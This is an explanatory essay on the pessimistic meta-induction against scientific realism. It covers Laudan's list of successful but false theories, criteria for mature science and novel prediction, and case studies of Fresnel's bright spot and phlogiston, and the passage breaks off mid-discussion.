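# Replies to the pessimistic meta-induction: immature theories and selective realism

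## What is the pessimistic meta-induction, and what does it threaten?

The pessimistic meta-induction is an argument from the history of science against the view that successful scientific theories are true. Many past theories explained and predicted a good deal, and scientists accepted them for decades or longer, yet scientists today regard them as false. If successful theories have so often been false, the success of present theories would seem to give little reason to believe them. The argument is called a "meta"-induction because it generalises about theories, whereas an ordinary scientific induction generalises about natural events. Its best-known version comes from the American philosopher Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), although commentators disagree about whether he meant it as an induction.

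The pessimistic meta-induction is an argument against scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including what they state about things we cannot observe. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, gives the examples of the atomic theory of matter, the theory of evolution and medical claims about the role of viruses and bacteria in infectious disease. In this debate, an unobservable is an entity or process that a theory posits but unaided senses cannot detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* classes planets and platypuses as observable, and proteins and protons as unobservable even though instruments can detect them. An anti-realist can accept everything a theory implies about planets and instrument readings without believing in protons.

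Reference is the relation between a term and the thing in the world that it picks out. Hilary Putnam, whose writings of the 1970s set much of the agenda for this debate, used a charitable standard, on which a term refers if something in the world roughly fits the theory's description. By that standard Dalton's "atom", Mendel's "gene" and Bohr's "electron" all refer, although the three scientists were wrong about many of the properties of atoms, genes and electrons. "Phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off, does not refer to anything. Neither does "ether", the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through.

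Few realists think present theories are exactly right, so they speak of approximate truth, which a strictly false theory has if it is close to the truth. The stock example is Newtonian mechanics, which is false but still good enough for most engineering. In current physics, general relativity and quantum field theory contradict one another, as Lyons points out in *Scientific Realism* (2025), so at least one of them is at best approximately true. Approximate truth has no agreed definition. Laudan examined a proposal in the style of Karl Popper, on which a theory is approximately true if it has more true consequences than false ones. He objected that such a theory could have failed every test so far, because the consequences scientists happen to have tested might all be false.

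### The no-miracles argument

Realists usually defend their view with the no-miracles argument, which Putnam stated in 1975. He wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...". If our theories are approximately true, we would expect their predictions to come out right as often and as exactly as they do, whereas if they were far from the truth, this success would be an unexplained coincidence.

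J. J. C. Smart had argued along similar lines in the 1960s. He reasoned that the behaviour of cloud chambers and galvanometers is unsurprising if electrons exist, but a cosmic coincidence if they don't. Lyons usefully distinguishes this argument from Putnam's. Smart infers electrons from tracks in a cloud chamber, which is reasoning within physics, whereas Putnam infers the truth of theories from their success. Putnam's inference can therefore be tested in a way that Smart's can't, by checking whether past theories that were successful were also true.

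Realists have since narrowed the kind of success they appeal to. Following Alan Musgrave in the 1980s, many rest the argument on novel prediction, which means correctly predicting facts that were not used to build the theory, even if they were already known. A theory that scientists adjusted to fit known facts will fit them whether or not it is true, so there is no coincidence to explain.

### Laudan's argument

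Putnam himself warned in 1978 of a "disastrous" meta-induction, whose conclusion is that no term in use now will turn out to refer, just as no theoretical term from the science of fifty or more years ago referred. Henri Poincaré had answered a popular version of the same worry in 1900 by pointing to equations that scientists kept after abandoning the theories around them. Putnam's own remedy was a causal theory of reference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* sets out. On this theory, "electricity" refers to whatever causes the electrical effects for which somebody introduced the word, so physicists with different theories can be talking about the same thing. The difficulty is that nearly every term then refers, because nearly every set of phenomena has some cause.

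Laudan's paper attacked a set of claims that he called convergent realism. On this view, theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, their terms refer, and later theories are closer to the truth than earlier ones. New theories preserve the theoretical relations and apparent referents of old ones and explain why the old ones worked. The view holds that these claims together are the best explanation, if not the only one, of why science succeeds. Laudan conceded that science is successful and that probably no realist held all of these claims. But he used a relaxed standard of success, by which a theory succeeds if it explains a range of things, covers a wide field and yields predictions that tests confirm. By a much stricter standard, he argued, most of science would be unsuccessful and realists would have nothing left to explain.

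Laudan then questioned the links between success, reference and truth in both directions. A theory can refer to real things and still be unsuccessful. The chemical atomism of the eighteenth century did so badly that most chemists abandoned it. William Prout's hypothesis that heavier atoms consist of hydrogen atoms faced repeated apparent refutations through most of the nineteenth century, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents fared poorly for some thirty years before geologists adopted a much modified version. All of these theories posited things that exist by Putnam's standard. Laudan also objected that nobody had shown that approximate truth entails success. Lyons has since argued for the stronger claim that approximate truth does not even make success likely. If we changed current physics only by raising the charge of the electron by one part in a billion, the resulting theory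 would be extremely close to current physics, but it would imply that matter repels matter, so that there would be no universe like ours.

The no-miracles argument depends on inferring truth from success, and Laudan used historical cases to challenge that inference. His main examples were the ethers and subtle fluids of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century physics and chemistry. Physicists used the optical ether to explain reflection, refraction, interference, diffraction and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory made the surprising prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and experiment confirmed it. "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" Laudan wrote. He thought the ether theories were more successful than the atomic theories of the same period, even though "atom" referred to something real and "ether" did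 not.

To get from failed reference to falsity he needed one further premise, that no theory is approximately true unless its central terms refer. If there were nothing like genes, he argued, a genetic theory could not be close to the truth however well confirmed it was. With that in place he listed a dozen theories that in his view were once successful and well confirmed but had central terms that refer to nothing:

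- the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, which carried the planets round;
- the humoral theory of medicine, on which health depends on a balance of bodily fluids;
- the effluvial theory of static electricity, which traced attraction to an emitted substance;
- catastrophist geology, with its universal flood;
- the phlogiston theory of chemistry;
- the caloric theory, on which heat is a fluid;
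- the vibratory theory of heat;
- vital force theories in physiology;
- the electromagnetic ether;
- the optical ether;
- the theory of circular inertia, on which undisturbed bodies can keep moving in circles;
- theories of spontaneous generation, on which living things arise from lifeless matter.

Some reprints, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have a thirteenth entry, the gravitational ether of Fatio and LeSage. Laudan said that he could extend the list "ad nauseam", and that for every highly successful past theory now thought to refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones that substantially do not. Philosophers have long cited this six-to-one ratio, but it is a guess, which Laudan introduced with "I daresay" and did not base on a count. The list is also very mixed, and he hardly discussed whether each entry had the sort of success that realists care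 about.

Laudan thought the problem went beyond reference. Geologists before the 1960s who denied that continents move sideways were talking about real continents, and their science was successful by ordinary standards, but they were wrong about many of the basic mechanisms. Laudan knew of no sense of approximate truth that a realist could use and that would cover their theories.

One passage bears directly on selective realism, the later view that a theory's success justifies belief in only some of its parts. A realist might say that success shows only that some of a theory's central terms refer. Laudan thought this gave up too much. Realists such as Richard Boyd had insisted that evidence for a theory supports all of it, including its deepest claims about unobservables. This largely set them apart from positivists, who held that the evidence supports only the observable parts. If the evidence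 supports only some of the theory, the deepest claims may be the unsupported ones. The realist would also lose the reason for requiring new theories to keep the referents of old ones.

His conclusion was more modest than the argument's reputation suggests. He claimed only to have shown that realists had not yet explained the success of science and had no explanation at all for the success of theories like those on the list. He did not claim to have refuted realism in principle.

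### Three forms of the argument

What the list proves depends on the argument one builds on it, and philosophers have built at least three.

The plainest version of the argument is an induction from the fact that most successful past theories were false to the conclusion that most successful present theories are probably false as well. Laudan drew this inference in a 1977 book, and many readers also find it in his 1981 paper. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, sets out three conditions that must hold for it to follow that any given successful present theory is probably false. Most successful theories, past and present taken together, must be false according to current knowledge; present theories must not differ from past ones in any feature that a realist could use to explain success; and there must be no other reliable sign of truth.

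An opponent can therefore attack the sample or the likeness between past and present theories. The sample is weak because Laudan chose cases that suited his point, and because nobody has settled how to count theories, which makes it unclear what his six-to-one ratio measures. The likeness is doubtful because present theories may rest on evidence of a different quality. The argument also runs into trouble if it moves from claiming that theories are false to predicting that they will be replaced, as Saatsi illustrates with an example adapted from Marc Lange. A company board of ten has seen 240 changes of membership in ten years, and a new member infers that most of the board will soon be gone. But all the changes may have happened in one seat while the other nine members stayed put. A long list of discarded theories might likewise come from a few unstable fields. Saatsi replies that this defeats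 a forecast of how many theories scientists will replace, but not the claim that present theories are probably false, because that claim is not about the future.

Psillos (1996), in *Scientific Realism and the 'Pessimistic Induction'*, took the real target to be the explanatory link between success and truth, and reconstructed Laudan's argument as a reductio, an argument that assumes the opponent's position and draws an unwelcome result from it. It has three premises:

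- (A) Theories that are successful now are approximately true.
- (B) If they are, past theories were not, because the entities they posited do not exist or the laws and mechanisms they described have no place in present science.
- (C) Those past theories were successful all the same.

Suppose, as the realist does, that modern chemistry is roughly right. Then phlogiston does not exist, and the phlogiston theory was false even though it was successful. So a theory can succeed without being true, and the realist loses the only ground for (A), which was the success of present theories. This does not show that (A) is false. Saatsi points out that the conclusion would stand even if every present theory were true, because it concerns whether success is a reliable test of truth, not whether any particular theory is true. The result is agnosticism about unobservables, which is enough for most anti-realists.

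Pointing out that Laudan's sample is unrepresentative does less damage to the reductio, because the reductio doesn't project anything from the sample onto present theories. Numbers still matter somewhat, since a reliable test may sometimes err, and how often it can err and still be reliable depends partly on the base rate of true theories. But the direct way to defeat the reductio is to deny (B) or (C), and either denial requires looking at the old theories themselves.

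Timothy Lyons (2015), in the handbook chapter *Scientific Realism*, prefers a modus tollens (if p then q; not q; therefore not p). If the realist's hypothesis that successful theories are approximately true were correct, there would be no successful theories that cannot be approximately true. The theories on the list are successful and cannot be approximately true. So the hypothesis is false, and the no-miracles argument fails with it, because each item on the list is a success that realists would have to call a miracle. This version does not depend on how large or typical the sample is. It also doesn't require deciding which theories are false, because when a successful past theory and its successful successor contradict each other, at least one of them is false.

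Psillos objects that a single counterexample would then suffice, and one from the present would do as well as one from the past, so the argument would not need the history of science. Lyons replies that further cases make the second premise more secure, and that each adds another success that realism cannot explain. This reply seems fair, but it also seems to concede that the argument gets stronger as cases accumulate, as inductive arguments do.

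Park raises a more serious objection in *In Defense of Realism and Selectivism from Lyons's Objections*, denying the first premise. Putnam wrote that theories in a mature science are "typically" approximately true. On this reading, realism is a claim about most successful theories, so a few false ones do not refute it, just as a few black swans do not refute the claim that most swans are white. Park says Putnam would admit a miracle if ninety in a hundred successful theories were false, but not if ten were. Lyons regards this as a retreat that tolerates miracles and so gives up the reason for being a realist. The wording favours Park. Laudan's statement of the realist thesis says that a successful theory is "probably" approximately true, and he rested his case on the frequency of the counterexamples as well as their existence. However, a realist who takes Park's position must still explain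 why the false theories succeeded, and the explanation should not apply equally well to the true ones.

### Where the two families of reply strike

The reductio shows most clearly how the two main families of realist reply differ. One family denies (C) by appealing to immature science. On this reply, humoral medicine and the crystalline spheres may have been entirely false, but they never had the kind of success that the no-miracles argument is meant to explain, because they belonged to immature fields or accommodated known facts without predicting new ones. The realist then needs a standard of maturity or success that can be applied without first checking which theories turned out false, and has to count any false theory that meets it as mature or successful. Fresnel's ether theory, which predicted the bright spot, is an obvious candidate.

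Selective realists can grant that Fresnel's theory was successful in every relevant sense, but they deny (B). Their strategy, which Psillos calls *divide et impera* (divide and rule), is to identify the parts of the old theory that produced its successes and show that the successor kept them. If it did, the successor's truth is no reason to call those parts false, and the old theory was approximately true in the respects that produced its success. This strategy requires giving up Boyd's view that evidence supports a theory as a whole, a concession Laudan warned against. Selective realists must also address Laudan's premise about reference, either by arguing that "ether" referred to something or by allowing that a theory can be partly right when a central term refers to nothing.

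Both replies are objections to the same premise in Lyons's version, that some successful theories cannot be approximately true. Realists who appeal to immaturity deny that the theories were successful, while selective realists argue that they can be approximately true. A realist can use both replies, the first to shorten Laudan's list and the second to address the theories that remain on it.

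## What makes a science mature?

Putnam's realism, like the convergent realism that Laudan attacked, applied only to mature sciences. Boyd (1983), in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*, said that mature sciences progress largely by approximating the truth ever more accurately. The usual example of an immature science is chemistry before Antoine Lavoisier, who in the 1770s and 1780s explained burning as combination with oxygen and dispensed with phlogiston. If chemistry before Lavoisier was immature, the fact that "phlogiston" referred to nothing is not evidence against realism as Putnam and Boyd stated it.

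Boyd's main argument for realism provides a reason for the restriction. Psillos reconstructs it in the chapter "In Defence of Scientific Realism" of *Scientific Realism: How Science Tracks Truth* (1999). Scientists rely on theories they already accept when they design experiments, calibrate instruments and decide which new hypotheses to test. These methods lead to correct predictions, and Boyd thought the best explanation was that the accepted theories are approximately right about the causes on which the methods depend. But the same reasoning suggests that badly mistaken background theories will tend to produce unreliable methods, which will tend to produce more mistaken theories. So we should expect Boyd's argument to work only for a science that already has some approximately true theories.

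This leaves open how to tell when a science has reached that stage. Without a test, a realist could dismiss any counterexample by calling the science immature. Philosophers have proposed at least three criteria.

### Limiting cases

The Polish philosopher Władysław Krajewski proposed in 1977 that a science is mature once each new theory has its predecessor as a limiting case, which means that the old theory's results follow from the new one under special conditions. For example, the momentum of a body with mass m and speed v is mv in Newtonian mechanics and mv/√(1 − v²/c²) in special relativity, where c is the speed of light. When v is much smaller than c, the square root is very close to 1 and the two formulas nearly agree. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, they differ by about five parts in a billion.

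Laudan objected that this definition threatens to make realism vacuous. Realists claimed to have discovered that later theories in mature sciences preserve earlier ones as limiting cases. If that is what "mature" means, the claim is true by definition, because any science in which a new theory did not preserve the old one would count as immature. Krajewski admitted that the thesis "becomes, indeed, analytical".

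The circularity does some harm, though less than Laudan suggests. It is still a fact about the world that Newtonian mechanics is a limiting case of relativity, and no definition settles whether theories related in this way are approximately true. But a realist can no longer cite the continuity of mature science as evidence, or set aside a counterexample because the science was immature. The criterion is also of little use for current theories, because we can't know whether a theory will stand in the right relation to its successor until we have the successor.

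Krajewski thought one testable claim remained, namely that every branch of science eventually matures. Laudan replied that no historical observation could refute this, because even if no science had yet produced theories related in the required way, Krajewski could say that every science eventually would. The claim is about as hard to confirm, since a science that has shown the pattern so far might break it at the next change of theory. Laudan seems to be right about this, but realists don't need the claim. They can hold that theories in mature sciences are approximately true and allow that some sciences will never mature.

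Laudan's other objection was that a realism confined to mature sciences can't explain why science in general succeeds, which is what realists wanted to explain. Many sciences that they would call immature have been successful for a very long time. This objection is a serious problem for Krajewski's criterion because a theory can succeed without preserving what came before it. Laudan's examples are the germ theory of disease, plate tectonics and wave optics, which all led to important discoveries although they did not keep the mechanisms of earlier theories.

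The criterion also risks excluding physics, which Putnam said "surely counts" as mature if any science does. By Laudan's definition of a limiting case, every quantity in the old theory must have a counterpart in the new one with nearly the same value. Nineteenth-century physicists made claims about the density of the ether, but special relativity has no ether, so nothing in it corresponds to that density. On this definition, nineteenth-century optics was immature. Laudan added that statistical mechanics had yet to recover the irreversibility of thermodynamics as a limiting case, so physics might not have been mature even in 1981. A realist could require only that the old equations reappear in the new theory. Much of optics would then pass, but the continuity would support belief only in the equations, not in the ether.

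### Predictions not written into the theory

The British philosopher John Worrall agreed that realists needed an independent criterion. In *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989), he proposed taking it from the no-miracles argument, and suggested that a science is mature once it has theories that predict general types of phenomena no one had written into them.

Philip Gosse's *Omphalos* (1857) is an example of writing a phenomenon into a theory. Gosse held that God had created the Earth recently, with fossils already in the rocks. His theory fits every fossil that anyone has found or will find, but only because he built the fossils into the theory, so we don't need to suppose that it is true to explain the fit. Psillos makes a similar point about theories understood as black boxes, which turn true observations into further true observations and describe nothing behind them.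 We can build a black box to organise the regularities we know, but that gives us no reason to expect it to predict others. If a theory describes real causes, it is less surprising that those causes have effects beyond the ones that led scientists to posit them.

Pierre Duhem, the French physicist and philosopher, recognized the importance of novel predictions in 1906. He denied that theories reveal the nature of hidden things, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated successful novel predictions as a sign that a theory had captured real relations among those things.

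Since Musgrave, many realists have adopted a definition of "novel" called use-novelty, which requires only that the theorist did not use the predicted fact in building the theory. A stricter definition, temporal novelty, requires that nobody knew the fact when the theorist proposed the theory.

A theorist can't use a fact that nobody knows, so a temporally novel prediction is also use-novel. The definitions differ on facts that were known but not used. The standard example is the slight shift, with each revolution, in the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Newtonian theory did not account for all of the shift, and later astronomers put the unexplained part at about 43 seconds of arc per century. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived this figure from general relativity without adjusting any constant to obtain it. The prediction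 was not temporally novel, because astronomers had known about the shift for more than fifty years, but philosophers such as Elie Zahar and Worrall have counted it as use-novel.

Realists have good reason to prefer use-novelty. If astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit less carefully and discovered the discrepancy only in 1920, general relativity would have fitted it equally well, and the fit would have needed explanation just as much. But whether a theorist used a fact can be hard to settle. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated the shift from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 seconds. Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. So Mercury's orbit played a part in the choice of theory, even though it fixed no constant in the final equations. Worrall's phrase "written into" suggests a narrower test, under which the prediction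 still counts as novel.

Because Worrall's criterion refers to general types of phenomena, it excludes much of the success of old astronomy. Ancient and medieval astronomers could predict where Mars would be in a year's time, but they had fitted their system of circles to its past motions and were extending a pattern they already had. They had not predicted a new type of phenomenon. The prediction would count as novel only on a careless reading of either definition, because nobody had yet observed Mars in that position on that date.

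The criterion largely avoids the circularity Laudan objected to, because a historian can find out what a theory predicted, and what went into building it, without knowing which theory replaced it or whether its terms refer. It can also give results that realists would not want, as one would expect if it is independent. By this criterion, optics was mature by the time of Fresnel's bright spot, so the optical ether stays on Laudan's list. The phlogiston theory also had some novel predictive success, so the criterion seems to count chemistry before Lavoisier as mature, although realists had used that chemistry as an example of an immature science.

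The testability objection does not apply either. Worrall's criterion does not require every science to mature, and historical cases could now count against the claim that theories in mature sciences are approximately true.

On scope, Worrall can reply that much of the success of immature science came from adjusting theories to known facts, and so is no coincidence. A similar reply covers practical success that owed little to theory. Seventeenth-century physicians could relieve malarial fevers with cinchona bark, but they had learned of the remedy from experience, so we can explain its success without supposing that the theory of the humours was true.

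Laudan would not have accepted that all the successes of immature science were of this kind, because he said many of the theories on his list were successful by every standard he could think of, including prediction. Vickers (2016), in *Towards a realistic success-to-truth inference for scientific realism*, replies that most of these theories don't appear to have had any predictive success. He also points out that realists may raise the standard of success, since they are not committed to the approximate truth of most contemporary science. This seems right, but raising the standard means giving up the ambition Laudan attributed to them. A realist who relies only on novel predictions has no argument from success for believing a theory that merely organises known facts, however many.

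### A take-off point

Psillos also requires novel predictions, but adds that the theory's discipline must have reached a "take-off point", a stage at which its practitioners share a body of entrenched background beliefs. These beliefs mark out the subject and limit the hypotheses that people take seriously, and supporters of rival theories usually share them. In the study of heat, Psillos's examples include Newtonian mechanics, the impossibility of perpetual motion and the principle that heat flows from warmer bodies to colder ones. Physicists could accept all of these whether they thought heat was a fluid or a kind of motion.

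This condition connects maturity with Boyd's argument about method. If scientists use background theories to choose hypotheses and design tests, it makes sense to ask whether a discipline has any settled background theories. Historians can investigate that without first deciding whether the theories were true, so Psillos's criterion avoids the circularity in Krajewski's. It also makes the date of take-off an empirical question, though an imprecise one, because Psillos does not say how many beliefs a discipline needs or how firmly its members must hold them.

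Shared beliefs alone are a weak test of maturity. Galenic physicians agreed about the humours for well over a thousand years, and this agreement shaped what they counted as a reasonable diagnosis or treatment. Humoral medicine could therefore pass as a mature science by the standard of entrenchment. Worrall's criterion already excludes it because it made no novel predictions.

The maturity condition makes a difference only when a theory predicts something new in an immature discipline. Phlogiston chemistry might be such a case, if eighteenth-century chemists had too little in common for their discipline to count as mature. But Laudan's objection about scope is then stronger. The realist can't say that the chemists had adjusted the theory to fit the facts, because the predictions were novel. If the realist explains the success by the theory's partial truth, the immaturity of chemistry no longer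 matters. If the realist calls it luck, a critic will ask why the successes of mature science could not be luck as well.

### From whole sciences to single theories

Boyd and Putnam applied the word "mature" to whole sciences. Worrall's criterion does too, but it makes a science's maturity depend on whether some of its theories have predicted new types of phenomena. Cosmology illustrates why a realist can't rely only on the maturity of a whole science. In the 1950s Gerald Whitrow and Hermann Bondi debated whether cosmology was a science at all. Whitrow's standard was unanimity among its practitioners, and Bondi's was whether observation could refute its theories. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (2025) argues that cosmology has since met both standards and has repeatedly produced novel successes. But cosmologists also discuss many competing models of the first moments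 of the universe. These can't all be true, and the success of the field as a whole gives us little reason to believe any particular one.

The realist therefore has to ask whether the theory in question has made successful novel predictions. Vickers describes a gradual shift across the debate from "global" arguments about the success of science to "local" ones about individual theories, and suggests that Laudan's attention to individual theories may have encouraged it. Once the question is about a single theory, it is hard to see what the maturity of its science adds. In *Quests of a Realist*, a review of Psillos's book, Redhead describes novel prediction as the crucial feature of the mature sciences, which brings maturity very close to novel predictive success.

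One reason to keep them apart is that very bad theories can yield novel predictions. Vickers discusses Immanuel Velikovsky, who argued in 1950 that Jupiter had expelled Venus as a comet and that Venus had passed close to the Earth in historical times. He inferred that the surface of Venus must be hot, and it is. The prediction was novel, but no realist would want to call the theory approximately true.

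Requiring a mature science does not clearly exclude this case. Planetary astronomy in 1950 was mature by any of the criteria above, and Velikovsky was making claims about planets. One could reply that his theory was not part of that science, since it conflicted with what astronomers believed about how planets move. But excluding theories for contradicting established beliefs is risky, because some of the best theories in history have done so.

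Vickers explains the failure differently. "Hot" is so vague that a great many temperatures would have made the prediction correct. Realists should therefore ask how risky a prediction was as well as whether it was novel. One measure that goes back to Popper uses the difference P(e|hb) − P(e|b), which is the probability of the predicted result e given the theory h and background knowledge b, minus its probability given b alone. If a theory makes a result certain, the difference is 0.5 when the result had a probability of 0.5 without the theory, and 0.999 when it had a probability of 0.001.

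Background knowledge appears in both terms, which gives maturity a modest role. In a field with few settled beliefs, we may have no good way to tell whether a prediction was risky. People can be surprised by a result merely because they know little about the subject.

Maturity might also affect the proportion of true theories among those scientists consider. Suppose that a true theory passes a demanding test 95% of the time and a false one passes 5% of the time. If 20 of the 1,000 theories proposed in one field are true, we should expect 19 true theories and 49 false ones to pass, so only about 28% of the theories that pass are true. If 300 of the 1,000 proposed in another field are true, we should expect 285 true theories and 35 false ones to pass, so about 89% are true. Passing the test would then be a much better indication of truth in the second field than in the first.

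Boyd's account suggests why a mature science might resemble the second field. Scientists with approximately true background theories will tend to propose better hypotheses. But this supports optimism only if the background theories are approximately true, and scientists' firm belief in them does not show that they are. Nineteenth-century physicists firmly believed in the ether. If the realist defines a mature science as one whose background theories are approximately true, the claim that mature sciences contain approximately true theories becomes true by definition, which was Laudan's complaint against Krajewski. If the realist instead argues that the background theories are true because they made successful novel predictions, the argument again depends on novel prediction.

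Maturity may help to explain why some successes are better evidence than others, but realists have no independent test of it that could replace examining the predictions. They can shorten Laudan's list more usefully by asking whether each theory made novel predictions that were risky enough to need explaining. Musgrave thought that "few, arguably none" of Laudan's theories had any novel predictive success. Vickers points out that the difference between "few" and "none" matters a great deal, because a single exception would refute the realist claim that novel success always indicates approximate truth.

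## Which false but successful theories remain when the immature cases are removed?

The table below applies the test of novel prediction to the twelve theories on Laudan's list. A theory passes if it made a successful use-novel prediction. Several entries are families of theories that changed over a century or more, so some verdicts depend on the version considered.

| Theory | What it explained | Successful prediction it was not built to fit | Verdict |
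|---|---|---|---|
| Crystalline spheres | Why the planets keep circling the Earth | None from the spheres themselves | Drops out |
| Humours | Illness, temperament, the supposed benefits of bleeding | None known | Drops out |
| Electrical effluvia | Why rubbed amber attracts chaff | None known | Drops out |
| Catastrophist geology | Sea shells on mountains, breaks in the fossil record | None from the universal flood | Drops out |
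| Phlogiston | Burning, and the smelting of metals | "Inflammable air" turns a calx into metal | Remains, with some dispute |
| Caloric | Expansion on heating, the flow of heat | The speed of sound in air | Remains |
| Vibratory theory of heat | Heating by friction, the likeness of radiant heat to light | Possibly the polarisation of radiant heat | Unclear |
| Vital forces | The growth and organisation of living things | Gill slits in human embryos | Doubtful |
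| Electromagnetic ether | Electric and magnetic forces | The speed of light from electrical measurements; radio waves | Remains |
| Optical ether | Reflection, refraction, interference, polarisation | The bright spot | Remains |
| Circular inertia | Why we do not notice the Earth's rotation | A stone dropped from a moving ship's mast lands at its foot | Doubtful |
| Spontaneous generation | Maggots in meat, microbes in broth | None that survived better experiments | Drops out |

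The crystalline spheres drop off the list because astronomers didn't need them to predict anything. Medieval astronomers calculated a planet's position from a system of circles, and would have got the same answer without assuming that anything solid carried the planet. The spheres did imply that a comet could not cross the regions they were supposed to fill, but Tycho Brahe's measurements put the comet of 1577 on such a path, well beyond the Moon. Lyons (2016), in *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*, refers to work by Christián Carman and José Díez that credits Ptolemy's model of the planets with novel successes. If they are right, realists have to explain the success of Ptolemy's circles, but that would add a new theory to the list and would not restore the spheres.

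Humoral physicians could explain nearly any outcome once it had happened. If a patient recovered after bleeding, the bleeding had restored the balance of the fluids, and if the patient died, the imbalance had been too great. Bleeding itself had a poor record. In 1835 the Paris physician Pierre Louis reported that pneumonia patients bled in the first four days died more often than those bled later.

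The effluvial theory made no successful novel predictions, and one version of it made a false one. William Gilbert proposed in 1600 that rubbed amber gives off a thin vapour that draws light bodies to it. Niccolò Cabeo later suggested that the vapour pushes the air away and that the returning air carries the bodies along, which implies that amber should attract nothing in a vacuum. Robert Boyle tested this with an air pump, and the amber still attracted. In 1729 Stephen Gray found that electrical attraction could travel along hundreds of feet of thread, which nobody had derived from the theory. The electrical fluid is a better case for Laudan, who discusses it in the same paper but leaves it off the list of twelve. Benjamin Franklin, who thought of electricity as a fluid, proposed in 1750 that a pointed iron rod could draw it from a thundercloud, and French experimenters drew sparks from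 such a rod in 1752.

Catastrophist geologists made some good predictions, but they didn't derive them from the flood. William Buckland, who then believed in a universal flood, inferred from the bones in a Yorkshire cave that hyenas had once lived there. He then watched a captive hyena crack an ox bone, and it left the same kind of fragments and toothmarks. The hypothesis about hyenas produced this success, and geologists still accept it. Spontaneous generation also seemed to have a success when John Needham boiled and sealed some broth in the 1740s and found it full of microbes a few days later. Lazzaro Spallanzani boiled his flasks for longer and sealed them better, and nothing grew.

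The doubtful cases are harder to dismiss. In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers cites a prediction by the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel, who believed that a goal-directed vital force guides the growth of an embryo. In 1811 Meckel predicted that human embryos would pass through a stage with gill slits, and anatomists found the slits in the late 1820s. But Meckel seems to have relied on the idea that the embryos of higher animals pass through the forms of lower ones, which one could believe without believing in a vital force. Similarly, Galileo's circular inertia implies that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship will land at its foot, as Pierre Gassendi confirmed on a galley in 1640. The prediction requires only that the stone keep the ship's forward speed for a second or two, and in that time it travels too short a distance for anyone to tell a circle round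 the Earth from a straight line. Laudan's label "vibratory theory of heat" could cover several theories, and the claim that heat is a vibration of the particles of matter is not clearly false.

Caloric, phlogiston, and the optical and electromagnetic ethers remain. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low. James Clerk Maxwell used electrical measurements to calculate how fast a disturbance should travel through his electromagnetic ether, and his result was within 2% of the measured speed of light. Vickers reports that philosophers have gradually come to accept that caloric, phlogiston and the nineteenth-century ethers all had novel predictive success. The optical ether is the clearest of these cases, and phlogiston is the most disputed.

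### The bright spot

In 1817 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced a prize for work on diffraction, the spreading and fringing of light at the edges of objects. Three of the five judges, Laplace, Jean-Baptiste Biot and Siméon-Denis Poisson, favoured the particle theory of light. Augustin Fresnel submitted a memoir that treated light as waves. He took every point on a wavefront to be a source of new, smaller waves, and he calculated the light at any place beyond by adding up the waves that arrive there. Waves that arrive in step reinforce one another, and waves half a wavelength out of step cancel. The fringes he calculated for a straight edge, a narrow slit and a thin wire agreed closely with his measurements.

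Most of Fresnel's sums had no exact solution, but Poisson noticed that the sum for the centre of a round disc's shadow had one. That solution implied that this point should be as bright as if the disc were not there.

A simpler argument shows why. Divide the wavefront into rings centred on the line from the source to the point, so that each ring is half a wavelength farther from the point than the one inside it. Light from neighbouring rings then arrives out of step. If the rings contribute amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the total is

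a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄ + …

The contributions shrink very slowly from ring to ring, so each one nearly cancels half of the one before it and half of the one after. This leaves a total of about half the first, ½a₁. A disc that covers the first two rings removes a₁ and a₂ and leaves a₃ − a₄ + a₅ − …, or about ½a₃. Since a₃ is almost the same as a₁, the disc makes almost no difference. Elsewhere in the shadow, the disc's edge cuts across the rings and most of the remaining light cancels.

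François Arago, another of the judges, tested the prediction with a metal disc two millimetres across, fixed to a glass plate with wax. A disc of that size covers almost exactly two rings for a parallel beam of green light and a screen one metre away. Arago found the spot, and Fresnel won the prize in 1819.

The prediction was novel on the definition most realists use, since Fresnel had not considered discs when he built the theory. It was not quite novel on the stricter definition, because Joseph-Nicolas Delisle had seen a bright spot of this kind in 1715 and Giacomo Maraldi in 1723, though nobody involved in 1818 seems to have known of their observations. The prediction was also very risky. Nobody who thought of light as particles moving in straight lines had any reason to expect light at the centre of a shadow, and by the usual account Poisson thought he had found an absurd consequence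 that would refute the theory. Vickers uses the case to argue that a prediction need not be numerical to be impressive, especially if nobody would have thought of the phenomenon without the theory.

Worrall has argued from the judges' report that the spot impressed them less than the textbooks suggest, and it certainly did not convert Biot and Poisson to the wave theory. The judges' reaction matters to the history of how scientists change their minds, but it has no bearing on the no-miracles argument, which is about how a false theory could have got the answer right. Optics was also mature by then, so the optical ether stays on the list, and a realist who wants to answer the case has to ask whether the calculation needed the ether.

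### Phlogiston and inflammable air

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the early eighteenth century from the work of Johann Joachim Becher. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so on this theory it must be rich in phlogiston. A metal heated in air loses its phlogiston and leaves a powder called a calx. When a smelter heats the calx with charcoal, phlogiston passes from the charcoal into the calx and restores the metal. According to Blumenthal and Ladyman, the theory had become the most influential in chemistry by 1766.

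If phlogiston theory had only explained these known facts, it would be removed along with the theory of humours. But in 1766 Henry Cavendish described a gas that metals give off when they dissolve in acids. Chemists called it inflammable air, and we call it hydrogen. Cavendish thought it came from the metal, and he and others came to identify it with phlogiston. If they were right, a calx heated in inflammable air should absorb the gas and turn into metal without any charcoal.

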